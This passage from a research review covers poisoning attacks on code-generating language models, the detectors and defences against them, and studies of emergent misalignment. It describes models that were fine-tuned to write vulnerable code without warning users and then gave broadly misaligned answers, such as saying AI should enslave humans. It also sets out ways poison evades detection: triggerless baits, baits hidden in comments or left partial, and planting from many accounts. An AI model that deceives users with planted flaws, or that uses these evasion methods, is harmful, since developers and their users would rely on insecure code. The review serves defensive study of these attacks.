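Nobody knows the true rate of poisoning in public code, and one in 1,000 may well be too high. The 140 planted files discussed earlier would make up about one in every 3,100 files in a sample of 432,243. The false-positive rate is uncertain too. Improta built her dataset from security benchmarks, so Semgrep might flag fewer files in an ordinary corpus, where most code has little to do with security.

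A defender could also search only the security-related files, where the poison is more concentrated. If these files make up a tenth of the corpus and contain all the poison, and Semgrep flags 22% of the clean files among them (the rate inferred from Improta's totals), precision rises to about 2.7%. That is more than three times the earlier figure but still very low.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

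Newer studies report better results, but most of them tested poison that contains a trigger, and at rates of 1% or more.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, suspected that earlier researchers had used spectral signatures badly. They tried 28 configurations against nine attacks, each of which added one of three kinds of trigger to 1%, 5% or 10% of the training examples. The usual configuration was not the best for six of the nine. In one case, the attack worked 100% of the time after clean-up with the usual configuration and 4% of the time after clean-up with the best one.

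However, no configuration was best at every poisoning rate. Measuring variation in ten or more directions instead of one to three worked far better at 1% poisoning, but slightly worse at 5% and 10%. A defender would therefore need some idea of the poisoning rate to choose a configuration. The researchers also removed 10% or 15% of the data each time, so at 1% poisoning, at least nine out of ten removed examples would be clean even if the method caught all the poison.

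Le and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned examples removed did not reliably predict whether the attack still worked. The few that remain may be enough for it to succeed, as Souly and colleagues' results suggest. Le and colleagues tested only attacks that made a model write a false summary of a function, so their results may not apply to attacks that make a model write insecure code.

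*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents KillBadCode, a detector that looks for tokens that make code harder to predict. It trains a simple language model on about 2,000 clean pieces of code to predict each token from the three before it. It then deletes each token of the suspect code in turn and checks whether the rest becomes easier to predict. For example, if an attacker has added the letters `rb` to many variable names, deleting them makes the code easier to predict. The detector adds up each token's improvements over the whole dataset, treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers, and removes every example that contains one.

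In 20 tests, mostly with 1% of the examples poisoned, the detector flagged every poisoned example, with an average false-positive rate of 8.3%. These rates imply a precision of about 11% when 1% of examples are poisoned and 1.2% when 0.1% are. The paper reports much higher precision, usually around 90% or more, which is roughly what the same error rates would give if half of the examples were poisoned.

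Sun and colleagues didn't test the detector on poisoned code that has no trigger. It would probably fail there, because such code needn't contain any strange text to delete. For example, `verify=False` is normal Python. They also tried the common word `get` as a trigger, which kept the code natural but made the attack much weaker, because the word already appears in 61% of the Python examples and the model has learned to connect it with many other things. This result is reassuring about attacks that depend on a trigger word, but not about triggerless poisoning.

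Two studies looked at smaller amounts of poison. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) found spectral signatures ineffective at extremely low poisoning rates, as expected from the formula for the required gap. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) attacked the search component that finds example code for a model to use. With only ten planted samples, the attacks were effectively undetectable by the methods tested, including activation clustering and spectral signatures. KillBadCode also failed to identify the triggers, so detectors can miss poison even when it uses a trigger.

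A defender might instead train a classifier on labelled examples of poison. *Train in Vain* (2026) did this with 100,000 training examples, half of them poisoned, a far easier setting than a real corpus. Any threshold that caught more of the poison also flagged too much clean code. The static analyser CodeQL raised identical alerts on clean and poisoned code. But the poison was harmless code meant to spoil a dataset for anyone who trains on it without permission, so a security scanner wouldn't be expected to flag it. The researchers say the classifier's failure doesn't prove that the poison is undetectable.

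Large language models may be better than fixed rules at recognising the insecure code that attackers plant. Some attackers disguise this code to evade scanners. Yan, Arora and colleagues tested several models on 300 disguised samples covering 15 types of vulnerability. GPT-4 found the flaw in 24% of them, while the newer GPT-5 mini found it in about 95%.

But all of those samples were vulnerable, so the test measured recall and not false alarms, which mostly determine precision. The tests by Lira, Fonseca and Baía, which gave models more of the surrounding program, also used known vulnerabilities rather than poisoned code. Even a model that recognised every vulnerability would flag accidental ones along with those planted by an attacker.

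Yan, Arora and colleagues examined the finished model, which avoids the problem of judging single files. Their tool, CodeScan, checks for a list of vulnerability types. For each type, it has 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would normally complete securely. It appends a possible next token to each program, lets the model continue, and compares the structure of the results, ignoring details such as variable names. If the same structure keeps appearing, GPT-5 mini checks whether it contains the vulnerability. CodeScan repeats this with other tokens until it finds a vulnerable structure or runs out of tokens or time.

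This is the only newer detector here whose developers tested it on insecure suggestions without an added trigger. For disabled certificate verification, it identified all 30 poisoned models, half of which had no added trigger. Across the three main vulnerability types, it wrongly flagged two of 27 clean models.

The poisoning rates, however, were 1% to 5% of a fine-tuning set, so the test doesn't show whether CodeScan would detect the fainter effect of a few files in a huge corpus. CodeScan also can't find a vulnerability that isn't on its list. The base rate matters for models too, because if one model in 100 were poisoned and the error rates stayed the same, only about 12% of the models it flagged would be poisoned.

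A positive result shows a developer which insecure pattern her model has learned, but not which files it came from. She can then search her corpus for that pattern, which is much easier than searching for unknown poison, although a search for `verify=False` will also find all the legitimate uses.

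## How ordinary insecure code changes what poisoning teaches a model

Legitimate uses of `verify=False` make the planted files harder to find, and the model also learned from them because they were in its training data. They might therefore help the attacker a second way, by giving the model more examples of the bait. The secure code in the same corpus might work against her.

### What clean models already suggest

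Schuster and colleagues measured the probability their GPT-2 model assigned to each bait before and after poisoning. They inserted lines that required a security choice into as many as 1,500 test files and averaged the results. The table covers their untargeted attack, in which they added the poisoned files to the training corpus.

| Bait | Probability before | Probability after | Top suggestion before | Top suggestion after |
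|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | 7.8% | 88.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| SSLv3 | 21.4% | 60.9% | 2.2% | 90.5% |
| Low iteration count | 8.0% | 24.5% | 0.6% | 77.4% |

The model had already learned all three baits from ordinary code. The clean model always ranked ECB among its top five suggestions but never first, and poisoning moved it from the middle of the list to the top. The clean model's ranking is less worrying because the encryption module offers few options, and the top five sometimes included `block_size`, which isn't a mode.

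These figures are dated, because the model had just over 100 million parameters and lacked the later training that turns a modern model into an assistant. They show how insecure code passes from a training corpus into a model's suggestions when nothing else intervenes.

These results don't show that familiarity helps an attack. SSLv3 had by far the highest probability beforehand, yet poisoning multiplied its odds by only about 6, compared with 88 for ECB. One likely reason for ECB's larger increase is that few of the training repositories selected an AES mode, so the 800 planted files had little to compete with. Pythia, the other model in the study, is an even clearer counterexample. Before the attack, ECB was among its top five suggestions in 73% of cases and SSLv3 in only 4%. Poisoning raised the probability of SSLv3 from 0.0% to 36.9% and left ECB at 0.0%.

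### Rare and common baits

Aghakhani and colleagues found that more common baits worked better. For each of four baits, they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on 80,000 Python files, 160 of them poisoned. They then gave the model 40 programs, each cut off just before a security-related call. They usually counted the attack as successful on a program if at least one of ten suggestions contained the bait.

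The attacks worked worst with the direct call to Jinja2, which occurred only seven times in the team's collection. They worked best with `send_file` (504 occurrences) and the unsafe `yaml.load` (87). The researchers think poison has to change a model more to make it suggest code that was rare in its training data. They expected each bait to be about as rare or common in the data the model had trained on before the experiment.

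The results for `send_file` fit this explanation. The unpoisoned model already suggested it for five of the 40 programs, and poisoning raised the success rate to as much as 80%. But the unpoisoned model never suggested the unsafe `yaml.load`, even in 50 attempts per program, and the attack targeting it also worked well.

Four baits are too few to establish a cause, and the researchers gave counts for only three. The baits also differ in how much secure code they compete with. Scaling those counts to a training set of 80,000 files gives a rough idea of the competition.

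| Bait | Secure calls | Natural insecure calls | Planted files | Insecure share | Insecure share if no natural code were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call to Jinja2 | 437 | 1 | 160 | 27% | 27% |
| Unsafe `yaml.load` | 280 | 11 | 160 | 38% | 36% |
| `send_file` | 29 | 66 | 160 | 89% | 85% |

The insecure shares also put Jinja2 last, but the differences come almost entirely from the number of secure calls, and the natural insecure calls hardly matter. The attack on Jinja2 may therefore have been less successful because `render_template` is so common, rather than because the bait is so rare. This estimate treats files and calls as equivalent and ignores everything the model learned before the experiment, so it can't rule out the researchers' explanation. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that varies the number of natural insecure examples while keeping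 the bait and the secure code fixed.

### Does secure code pull the model back?

If secure examples compete with the bait, adding more of them should weaken the attack. Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the training set to 160,000 files without adding poison, and the average success rate of the simplest attack fell only from 41.9% to 36.3%. Tripling the set for `send_file` lowered the best result from 80% to 77.5%. They attribute the small declines to large models' ability to memorise rare examples.

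Counting an attack as successful when at least one of ten suggestions contains the bait may also hide part of the effect. Suppose the probability of the bait in a single suggestion falls from 27% to 16%, as the insecure share for Jinja2 would if the clean data doubled. If the ten suggestions were independent, the chance that at least one contained the bait would fall only from 96% to 83%. A developer who accepts the first suggestion would benefit much more than the fall from 96% to 83% implies.

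Secure examples had a much larger effect when the attacker supplied them. In Schuster and colleagues' targeted attacks, the poisoned files used ECB where a feature of the target repository was present and CBC where it was absent. Fine-tuning a trained GPT-2 model on these files raised the probability of ECB from 8.4% to 73.1% in the target repositories and lowered it from 7.7% to 0.3% elsewhere. The secure examples made the model safer for everyone except the victim, which also makes such an attack harder to notice.

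Planting the files in the training corpus instead separated the targets from other code less cleanly. The probability of ECB rose to 48.7% in the targets and to 32.0% elsewhere.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

An attacker may not need to supply the contrasting examples herself. *Homeopathic Learning* kept the poisoned examples fixed and added clean examples without the trigger. The first two rows of the table are for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and the third is for a small image classifier.

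| Intended effect | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Rate without them | Rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in German when the user is Michael | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answer Michael as if living in the 19th century | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Read a digit with a white patch as a 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The poisoned examples for the first row were lists of numbers containing no German, written by a copy of the same model instructed to answer in German. Those for the second row were obsolete bird names from an 1838 book.

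Longer training doesn't explain the increase. Training on the poisoned number lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German.

The researchers suggest that clean examples resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the task of continuing a series of numbers always occurs together with the name Michael, so either could be linked to German. Training links German to the task because this takes a smaller change to the model. An ordinary question from Michael doesn't involve the task, so the model answers in English. The clean lists show the task without any influence of German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

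In a simplified statistical version, the share of the intended effect that appears when Michael asks an ordinary question is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n_p* + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n_c*)),

where *n_p* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the effect to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, *L* is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones. Unrelated clean data leaves it at 3%. In the real experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions likewise brought the German answers down to 0%.

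A public corpus contains plenty of clean code that closely matches the poisoned examples. If an attacker plants payment clients with `verify=False`, every ordinary client that leaves verification on is an example of the same task without the trigger. Those examples could help the model learn to associate the setting with payment clients. Natural uses of `verify=False` in other clients would weaken that association, so ordinary insecure code might make a targeted attack less selective. None of these studies tested either prediction on code.

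The effect may not matter much for planted code. The image classifier learned to misread patched digits of the kinds in the poison with or without clean data. The clean data mattered for spreading the error to other digits. A planted payment client shows the bait openly in the kind of file where the attacker wants it, so the model may learn it without help.

Scale is another problem. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones. Once a training batch (the group of examples processed in one step) averaged less than one poisoned example, adding clean data weakened the effect again. In a corpus of billions of files, most batches would contain no poison. The researchers also tested only small models and did not test pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

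Poisoning without a trigger shouldn't benefit at all, because secure examples would have no triggered context to set apart from the rest. In an experiment with number lists, removing the names from the lists eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested.

### The same insecure code with a different request

The text around insecure code can also change what a model learns from it beyond programming. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a *Nature* paper that follows up their 2025 preprint, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 invented programming tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant replied with code that contained a vulnerability, without warning the user.

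The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. A second model rated 20% of the answers to selected questions as misaligned (roughly, malicious or harmful), compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

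Betley and colleagues then trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for example to use in a security lesson. Neither these models nor models trained on secure code became similarly misaligned. The researchers therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters, and not just the content of its answers, because an assistant that inserts a flaw without telling the user is deceiving them, unless they asked for it.

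A static analyser that read only the code would raise the same alerts on both training sets, although one produced a far worse model. Insecurity in the training data is therefore also context-dependent, since the same code can be harmful or fairly harmless to learn from depending on the text around it.

However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples did give misaligned answers when the test questions contained cues from the training requests, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The explanation had confined the bad behaviour to similar conversations, much as the secure examples in a targeted attack confine the bait to the victim's repository.

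### Why public code has no such reported effect

Models train on a lot of insecure public code, but none of these studies reports that this alone makes them praise dictators. One difference is the proportion of insecure code. According to Betley and colleagues, other researchers found that broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the fine-tuning examples were insecure, far more than any base rate measured across whole collections of files.

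Diluting insecure code with harmless data may hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, so a developer who tested only ordinary conversation would have missed the problem. But when only 20% of the examples were insecure and an instruction told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate was 22.3%. GPT-4.1 reached 31.2%.

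Public code also has a different form, since a source file seldom shows an assistant betraying a user who asked for help. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that form can matter. Fine-tuning on human-written web documents about villains, domination and similar subjects didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial requests and replies made from the same content did. The documents weren't source code, so the result supports the explanation only indirectly.

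Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, likewise saw broad misalignment from natural human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. They also found that later training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment from insecure code on their tests. Dubiński and colleagues, however, found that their models could still misbehave when a question contained programming cues, even after training on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful conversation.

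These explanations are plausible, but the absence of a reported effect is weak evidence that there is none. Measuring any effect would require training two models on the same corpus, with the insecure code removed for one of them, and comparing them on tests that include programming cues. None of these studies made that comparison.

### A higher rate with no known cause

A model can write worse code in certain contexts even if nobody poisoned its training data. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security firm CrowdStrike, describes a possible case in DeepSeek-R1, an open model that a Chinese company released that January. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of the customer. It ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, producing 30,250 answers.

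Without added description, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code, although none of these details was relevant to the tasks.

Each rate is based on only 250 answers, and CrowdStrike highlighted the Tibet example from among 121 descriptions, so chance probably inflated that increase. A language model scored the answers, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had checked. That accuracy is adequate for comparing large groups, but scoring errors could affect a difference of eight percentage points.

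An attacker who had poisoned the model against Tibetan organisations would want this result, but CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have given these words negative associations, which affected the code as a form of emergent misalignment, though it says it lacks the information to determine the cause. The model also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, which at least shows that it treats the subject differently.

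Alternatively, the public code and text associated with these subjects may have taught the model worse habits by accident. Deliberate poisoning, political training and accidental patterns in the training data could all raise the rate by the same amount. Because DeepSeek published the model, anyone can repeat the test, but more answers would only measure the increase more precisely. To find out whether anyone intended the increase, an investigator would need to know what DeepSeek trained the model on and why.

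## Defences that do not need to identify the poison

An investigator has to find the source of a model's insecure suggestions to establish what caused them, but a defender who only wants to prevent them can delete or correct every file that contains `verify=False`, regardless of who wrote it or why. The main reply to the argument that nobody can identify the poison is that a defender can remove planted files even if they are indistinguishable from natural ones, as long as she is willing to lose the natural ones too.

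### Deleting every match

In the sample that Yan and colleagues searched, deleting every file that sets `verify=False` in a call to `requests.get` would remove only about 0.1% of all files, but 11% of those that call the function. The other 3,653 files that call it should be enough for a model to learn an ordinary call. The model would mostly lose examples of code that turns verification off for a reason.

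Deletion removes far more useful examples when the insecure form is the usual one. Deleting the insecure uses of Flask's `send_file` function would remove roughly 70% of the examples of sending a file, many of them harmless. *Broken by Default* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in AI-written code, describes a more extreme case. C programs often multiply two numbers to calculate how much memory to request. If the product is too large for the computer to represent, the program reserves too little memory and may write past the end of it. C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks a check for this, so deleting every unchecked request would leave few examples of how to allocate memory.

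A defender would probably search for many patterns at once. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, ran 686 Semgrep rules on 4.4 million Python functions from public repositories. Semgrep flagged 5% of the functions, but only about 1% for security. In *Taught by the Flawed*, the analyser Bandit flagged 6% of 113,811 functions. The two studies used different samples and different rules. For example, Bandit classes a web request without a time limit as a security problem, while Semgrep classes it as a best-practice issue.

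Deleting whole files removes more code than deleting only the flagged functions. If 1% of functions are flagged and each file has ten functions, up to 10% of files contain a flagged function.

Some developers filter their data despite this drawback. *aiXcoder-7B* (2024) describes a code model with seven billion parameters, whose developers deleted files from its pretraining data if the analyser SonarQube found problems in them. But *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) still presents such filtering as something model developers could consider, which suggests that it isn't yet routine.

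Deleting the files an analyser flags works even though the defender can't tell from a file's text what it is for or who planted it. It fails when the analyser misses the poisoned files, and an attacker can make up for partial filtering by planting more of them.

### What the model may lose

A model trained without any insecure-looking code would have seen fewer tests and little code for old systems. It might never have seen Go's `InsecureSkipVerify` next to a correct replacement check, or ECB used to hide packet numbers in QUIC. If a programmer asked it to read her company's old ECB-encrypted archive, it might write a program that can't decrypt the archive because it uses CBC.

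Filtering insecure code out of the training data might also make a model worse at recognising it, which would matter to anyone who uses the model to review programs. The closest evidence comes from toxic language. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data made a model less likely to produce such text, but also worse at identifying it. A general quality filter did worse, because it made the model less able to identify toxic text and more likely to produce it.

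*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested the opposite approach, adding toxic text to the pretraining data. The models got better at classifying toxic text and initially produced more of it. Later training removed this tendency more easily, apparently because the models represented toxicity more separately from other concepts. Too much toxic text could reduce this advantage.

That finding conflicts with a common argument for filtering early. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* holds that once a model has absorbed insecure patterns in pretraining, later efforts to correct it face "an uphill battle". *Broken by Default* offers some support, since telling models to write secure code improved results by only four percentage points on average. But an instruction in a prompt is a much weaker intervention than further training.

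The same study found that models can recognise flaws they write. When asked to review their own code, five models found 70 of its 89 vulnerabilities. They may have learned to do this from insecure code, or from security advice that describes `verify=False` and explains the danger. A defender could delete the insecure code and keep the advice. Toxic language may be harder to learn from descriptions, so the toxicity results might overstate the loss from deleting insecure code.

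### Training on cleaned data

Improta and colleagues tested whether deleting flagged functions from the training data improves the code a model writes. They fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on all 4.4 million functions. They fine-tuned a second copy on the 94% that remained after they removed the functions Semgrep had flagged or could not parse. Each copy then wrote the same 551,641 functions from English descriptions, and Semgrep checked the results. The security row in the table is calculated from the published totals and percentages.

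| | Before fine-tuning | All data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flagged issue | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Issues of every kind | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security issues | about 5,100 | about 5,000 | about 2,800 |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning cut the total number of issues by 69% and security issues by 45%. The difference of one percentage point on HumanEval could easily be due to chance, so deleting the functions had little effect on performance on ordinary programming problems.

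The remaining security issues may come partly from pretraining, since the model had already trained on two trillion tokens that the researchers could not inspect or clean. Because they could clean only the fine-tuning set, we can't tell from their results what would happen if a developer cleaned the pretraining data too.

The study also used Semgrep both to clean the data and to score the results, so the second model may have learned to avoid what Semgrep detects while keeping other weaknesses. The researchers checked 400 alerts by hand and judged 98% of them correct, but an alert can be correct without indicating a security risk. In one of their examples, a function hashes the identifier of a vehicle listing to fill a column in a table. The first model used MD5 and the second used SHA-256. Semgrep scores this as an improvement, yet nothing in the description suggests that the hash protects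 anything. If the column had to match existing MD5 values, the SHA-256 version would be wrong.

The experiment also doesn't measure the drawbacks that matter most here. The researchers had already excluded functions with "test" in their names, and HumanEval has no tasks that require code to connect to old devices or local servers. They didn't plant any poison or test whether the cleaned model could still recognise insecure code.

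*Taught by the Flawed* adds little evidence. It fine-tuned one copy of a small model on its full dataset and another on only the functions that passed Bandit's checks, then gave both the same five tasks. Both failed three tasks outright and solved a fourth securely. They differed in security only on the fifth, a database query. The copy trained on the full dataset put the user's name directly into the query, which lets an attacker insert commands. The copy trained on the filtered functions used a safe placeholder, but repeated the condition so many times that the query needed repair.

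### Correcting the code

A defender could instead correct insecure code and keep the rest of the file. Deleting the argument is enough to fix `verify=False`, because `requests` checks certificates by default. This would turn an attacker's payment clients into examples of secure ones. Some legitimate tests would no longer run, but code doesn't need to run to be used as training data.

ECB is harder to correct automatically. Changing `MODE_ECB` to `MODE_CBC` isn't enough, because CBC also needs an initialisation vector. A rule that handles the vector carelessly could train the model to make a different mistake.

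Programmers have already corrected some files. *Cracks in The Stack* compared the 583 million file versions in The Stack v2 with the history of nearly all public repositories. In a random sample, 17.3% of the versions had a newer one. The researchers searched the descriptions of the changes in these newer versions for words such as "fix" and "bug", and for the official identifiers of publicly known vulnerabilities.

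| | Full dataset | Smaller, deduplicated dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Has a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Newer version fixes a bug, as a share of the row above | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Fix names a known vulnerability, as a share of the row above | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Multiplying these shares implies that about 3% of all files in the full dataset have bug fixes and about 0.07% have fixes for known vulnerabilities. The 0.07% figure is probably too low, because programmers don't always name the vulnerability they fix, and most uses of `verify=False` never get an official identifier. The 3% figure is also rough, because three of the 20 changes the researchers checked weren't clearly bug fixes.

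Replacing these files would take little effort. Half of the newer versions dated from June 2020 or earlier, and the dataset appeared in 2024. But the researchers didn't train a model on the corrected files, so they didn't measure how much the replacements would improve the model's code.

Replacement would also do little against poison. An attacker has no reason to publish a secure version of her own file. If she altered a copy of somebody else's file, the copy no longer matches the original, so a later correction to the original won't lead the defender to the copy. An attacker might even use the method to add poison to the training data, by publishing a changed copy of a popular file and describing the change as a fix. The defender should therefore accept replacements only from the project that maintains the file.

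Corrected examples may also teach models less than one would hope. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, took 200 functions with known vulnerabilities and showed models either the vulnerable version or the patched one. Models shown the patched code reproduced vulnerabilities just as often as those shown the vulnerable code. These examples were in a prompt, though, and training on millions of files could work differently. The functions also came from BigVul, one of the datasets in which Risse and colleagues found many wrong labels, so some of the "vulnerable" versions may have been harmless.

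### Keeping the code and labelling it

The defender could keep insecure code and label it. She might run an analyser over the corpus and add a line such as "this file disables certificate verification" to the top of each match. If the analyser catches every case, the insecure setting never appears in unlabelled files, and training pushes the probability that the model writes it there towards zero. The model still learns from the labelled files what the setting looks like and where people use it.

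The experiments on insecure code with educational requests suggest that a stated context can change what a model learns, but they didn't test labels of this kind as a defence against poisoning. The unwanted behaviour also returned when a question resembled the training requests, which suggests a weakness in such labels. If a programmer opens an old file that already turns off verification in one place, the file's contents might have the same effect as the label.

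A label for the `verify=False` setting itself applies to an attacker's files and honest ones alike, so the defender doesn't have to judge anyone's purpose. A label for the file's purpose, taken from a folder name such as `tests`, would help a model learn that the setting belongs mainly in tests. But an attacker will keep her files out of test folders, so all of them would count as product code.

Commit history could add context, such as the date of a line or a note that it is a temporary workaround, but most files have little history. In *Cracks in The Stack*, 58% of the file versions were first versions that nobody had changed. A planted file that an attacker uploads once and never edits would therefore not stand out for its lack of history.

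### Limiting what one author contributes

The argument for indistinguishability assumes that a detector has access to only the files. A defender who also uses provenance can limit each author's influence without deciding who is honest. Suppose she caps each account at five files that call `requests.get`. An attacker who wants to plant 140 such files then needs 28 accounts. If she also rejects files from accounts less than a year old, the attacker has to set them up a year ahead.

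An absolute limit on files per account suits this threat better than a percentage. If an attack needs a roughly constant number of files, a limit of five per account stays just as strict as the corpus grows, while a limit of 0.01% of the corpus lets each account contribute more files.

The amount of training code lost depends on what the defender limits. Excluding every repository with more than 180,000 lines would have removed about 42% of Schuster and colleagues' training code. Keeping the first 180,000 lines of each would remove less, and a limit on each security-related function would remove less still, because it leaves the rest of a large project alone. The per-function limit would still discard useful code from a company that publishes 50 different clients, unless the defender set a higher limit for established organisations.

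Provenance records are often wrong. *Cracks in The Stack* found that 15.5% of the file versions in the full dataset appeared in more than one project. For two thirds of these, or about a tenth of all file versions, the dataset credited a different project from the earliest one the researchers could find. A limit per author would often count such a file against someone who had only copied it.

These errors probably affect honest code more than poison. A newly altered file has no earlier identical copy, so the first project to contain it is likely to be the attacker's. If she uploads the same file from many accounts to get around the limit, ordinary deduplication will remove most of the copies. The more serious weakness is that she can upload different files from each of many accounts, and the records may contain nothing that links the accounts.

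### Repairing the trained model

Fine-pruning changes the finished model, not the corpus. The defender runs trusted files through the model, removes the neurons that stay mostly inactive, and trains the remaining network on those files to restore its accuracy. She hopes that the poisoned behaviour depends on neurons that ordinary code rarely uses. She doesn't need to know the bait, the trigger or which files were planted.

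Schuster and colleagues found that fine-pruning worked well on GPT-2. After their untargeted attack, it cut the model's probability of suggesting ECB from 88.2% to 0.2% and SSLv3 from 60.9% to 1.3%. Both probabilities ended up lower than before the attack, so fine-pruning seems to have also removed some tendency to make insecure suggestions that the model had learned from ordinary code. However, the model's code-completion accuracy fell by up to 2.3 percentage points. Pythia's accuracy fell by about seven points, and its probability of suggesting ECB rose slightly.

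Aghakhani and colleagues had less success repairing models poisoned to suggest `send_file`. They first used 10,000 files that they had not poisoned, then repeated the repair with ten poisoned files among the 10,000. The table covers three attacks and a repair that removed 4% of the neurons in certain layers. It gives the share of test programs for which at least one of ten suggestions contained the bait. An epoch is one pass through the repair files.

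| Bait in the attacker's files | Before repair | Clean files, 3 epochs | Clean files, 10 epochs | Ten poisoned, 3 epochs | Ten poisoned, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the code | 80% | 70% | 55% | 80% | 65% |
| In comments | 77.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% | 80% | 67.5% |
| In comments, with part missing | 55% | 37.5% | 25% | 55% | 25% |

Even after the best repair, success rates were at least 25%, compared with 12.5% for the model before poisoning. Ten poisoned files eliminated the benefit of three epochs of training, but longer training recovered much of it. Removing 8% of the neurons gave similar results after ten epochs.

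A defender who picks her 10,000 repair files at random from a poisoned corpus can't assume they are clean. If one file in 3,100 is planted, as with 140 planted files in Yan and colleagues' sample, she will get about three. Ordinary insecure code could be a bigger problem. At the rate Aghakhani and colleagues found in their whole collection, 10,000 files would contain about eight natural calls to `send_file`. Their "clean" set may have contained nearly as many examples of the bait as the ten files they added did, though some of the natural calls were probably safe. This might help explain why the repair was incomplete, but the researchers didn't test it.

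The defender can at least screen a repair set of 10,000 files much more carefully than a corpus of four billion. She could delete every flagged pattern from the repair set without worrying much about the loss, because the model has already learned from the rest of the corpus.

### Baits that no rule describes

Deletion, automatic correction and labels for insecure code all depend on a rule that recognises the bait. Two of the attacks in the table were designed to avoid being recognised. One hides the bait in comments, which static analysers usually ignore, although a plain text search of the whole file still finds it. In the third attack in the table, no planted file contains the complete bait, and the model has to fill in the missing part from the victim's own code. This defeats a search for the full text but weakens the attack, which succeeded for about 20% of test programs across four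 baits, compared with about 42% when the complete bait was in the code.

An attacker can also disguise the bait so that an analyser doesn't recognise it. But honest programmers rarely write the disguised form, so a defender who learns of it can delete every instance and lose almost no legitimate code. Learning of it is difficult, and broader rules against suspicious techniques would remove a lot of ordinary code. When Yan and colleagues gave GPT-4, now an old model, 20 harmless snippets that used Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code, it labelled all 20 vulnerable.

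Some baits aren't insecure. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model to recommend its own libraries instead of a competitor's. No security rule would flag those libraries, and deleting every file that uses them would leave the model unable to help the company's legitimate customers. Limits on each author still apply, since they don't depend on what the code does. Fine-pruning might help too, but the defender would need repair files with a fair mix of suppliers, which is hard to define.
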